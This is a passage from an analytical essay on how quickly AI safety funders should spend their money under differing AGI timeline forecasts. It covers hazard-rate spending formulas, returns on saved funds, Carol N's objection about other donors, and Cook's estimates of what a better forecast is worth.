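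A safety funder needs to know the date after which its money can no longer change the outcome, and some of these events are poor guides to that date. AI that outperforms the best experts at mental work might escape human control long before robots can cut hair, and automation could take decades after that to spread through the economy. The event in the first row is therefore a better deadline than the one in the last, even for a funder who thinks Kokotajlo expects it too soon. A funder who shares Erdil's view of the same kind of event should spend at about a quarter of the rate that Kokotajlo's forecast implies.

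The surveyed researchers answered in 2023, before most of the recent shift. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and that people with the same training, employer and data still reach very different conclusions. They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than estimates to optimise around.

Taken literally, that advice rules out every model of the spending schedule. It applies most strongly to models that use only the median AGI date. A formula that uses the whole distribution already accounts for several scenarios and gives them explicit weights. But it doesn't make those weights reliable, so a spending rate such as 15.4% is better read as somewhere between 8% and 21%, depending on the tail.

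Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for revising a forecast, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. A funder could write such triggers into its spending plan. In the seven-year example, if a funder's probability that AGI is centuries away fell from 20% to 10% and its median stayed the same, it should raise its starting rate from 7.8% to 11.2%.

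### When people agree about the date

Carol N and MacAskill favor very different spending plans, even though they don't disagree about the forecast. Her main objection concerns the return on saved money. She accepts that AI shares could bring the very high returns that Forethought's episode expects, but argues that other future donors already hold those shares. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until its money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

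That disagreement has a large effect on the spending rate under the constant-hazard rule. With a median seven years away and a 7% return, the best rate is 15.4% a year. A 25% return lowers it to 7.7%, as much as the 20% far tail did. If money grows tenfold in five years, ηr is 13.8%, more than the hazard and the discount rate combined, and no plan is best because waiting longer is always better. If growth in other donors' money cancels the gain completely, as Carol N argues, the useful return is zero and the rate is 18.4%.

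### What a better forecast is worth

Cook extended the model he had built with Corlouer to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting its forecast. Using the corrected forecast, he compared the schedule the funder would otherwise have followed with the best schedule, and measured the gain in the discounted chance of success.

According to his summary, a funder that switches from near certainty in the Metaculus forecast to near certainty in the short one gains 40% by changing its schedule, and one that switches the other way gains 20%. The worked example in the body of the post gives 35% instead of 40%. For the alternate model, which covers the community's capacity instead of its money, the gains in the example are 18% and 45%. The gains are largest when safety is hard and smallest when it is easy, probably because almost any schedule does well in that case.

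The post contradicts itself about who gains most from correcting a wrong forecast. According to its discussion, people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain most, but its summary gives a larger figure for people who wrongly expected a long wait. The simple formula supports the discussion. With medians of five and 17 years, correcting a forecast that was too early adds 15% to expected progress, and correcting one that was too late adds 11%. A funder who spent too fast has lost the growth on that money, while one who spent too slowly can still spend it. The success curve in Cook's model could reverse this order, so it is unclear which correction helps more.

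In both the model and the formula, small corrections to the weights on the forecasts bring little benefit. Cook found almost no gain when the weight on the short forecast changes by less than ten points, or when it moves between 40% and 60%. In the formula, a funder who starts with even weights and learns for certain which forecast is right gains 2.3% in expected progress. That is equivalent to having 8% more money, or about $300 million for a funder with $4 billion. Research that would move the weight from 50% to either 40% or 60%, with equal chances, is worth only about 0.25% of the fund, or $10 million.

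Even $10 million would pay for a lot of forecasting, but its value depends on whether the fund is large enough to benefit and its managers are willing to change their plan. A researcher planning the next year has to spend time rather than money. Cook tried a rough model in which thinking about timelines takes time from other work but leads to better choices until AGI arrives. He asked readers to take it with "a massive grain of salt". The main lesson is that this thinking mostly helps people whose forecasts would change a lot if they did more of it.

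In 2022 a donor could also push for more spending without settling the date, because Cook thought the community was spending far too slowly even for someone who trusted the later forecast. That argument is weaker now. If half of Moskovitz's fortune is meant for AI safety, Coefficient Giving is spending between 6% and 12% of it this year, which is too slow if the median time to AGI is four years and too fast if it is 40.
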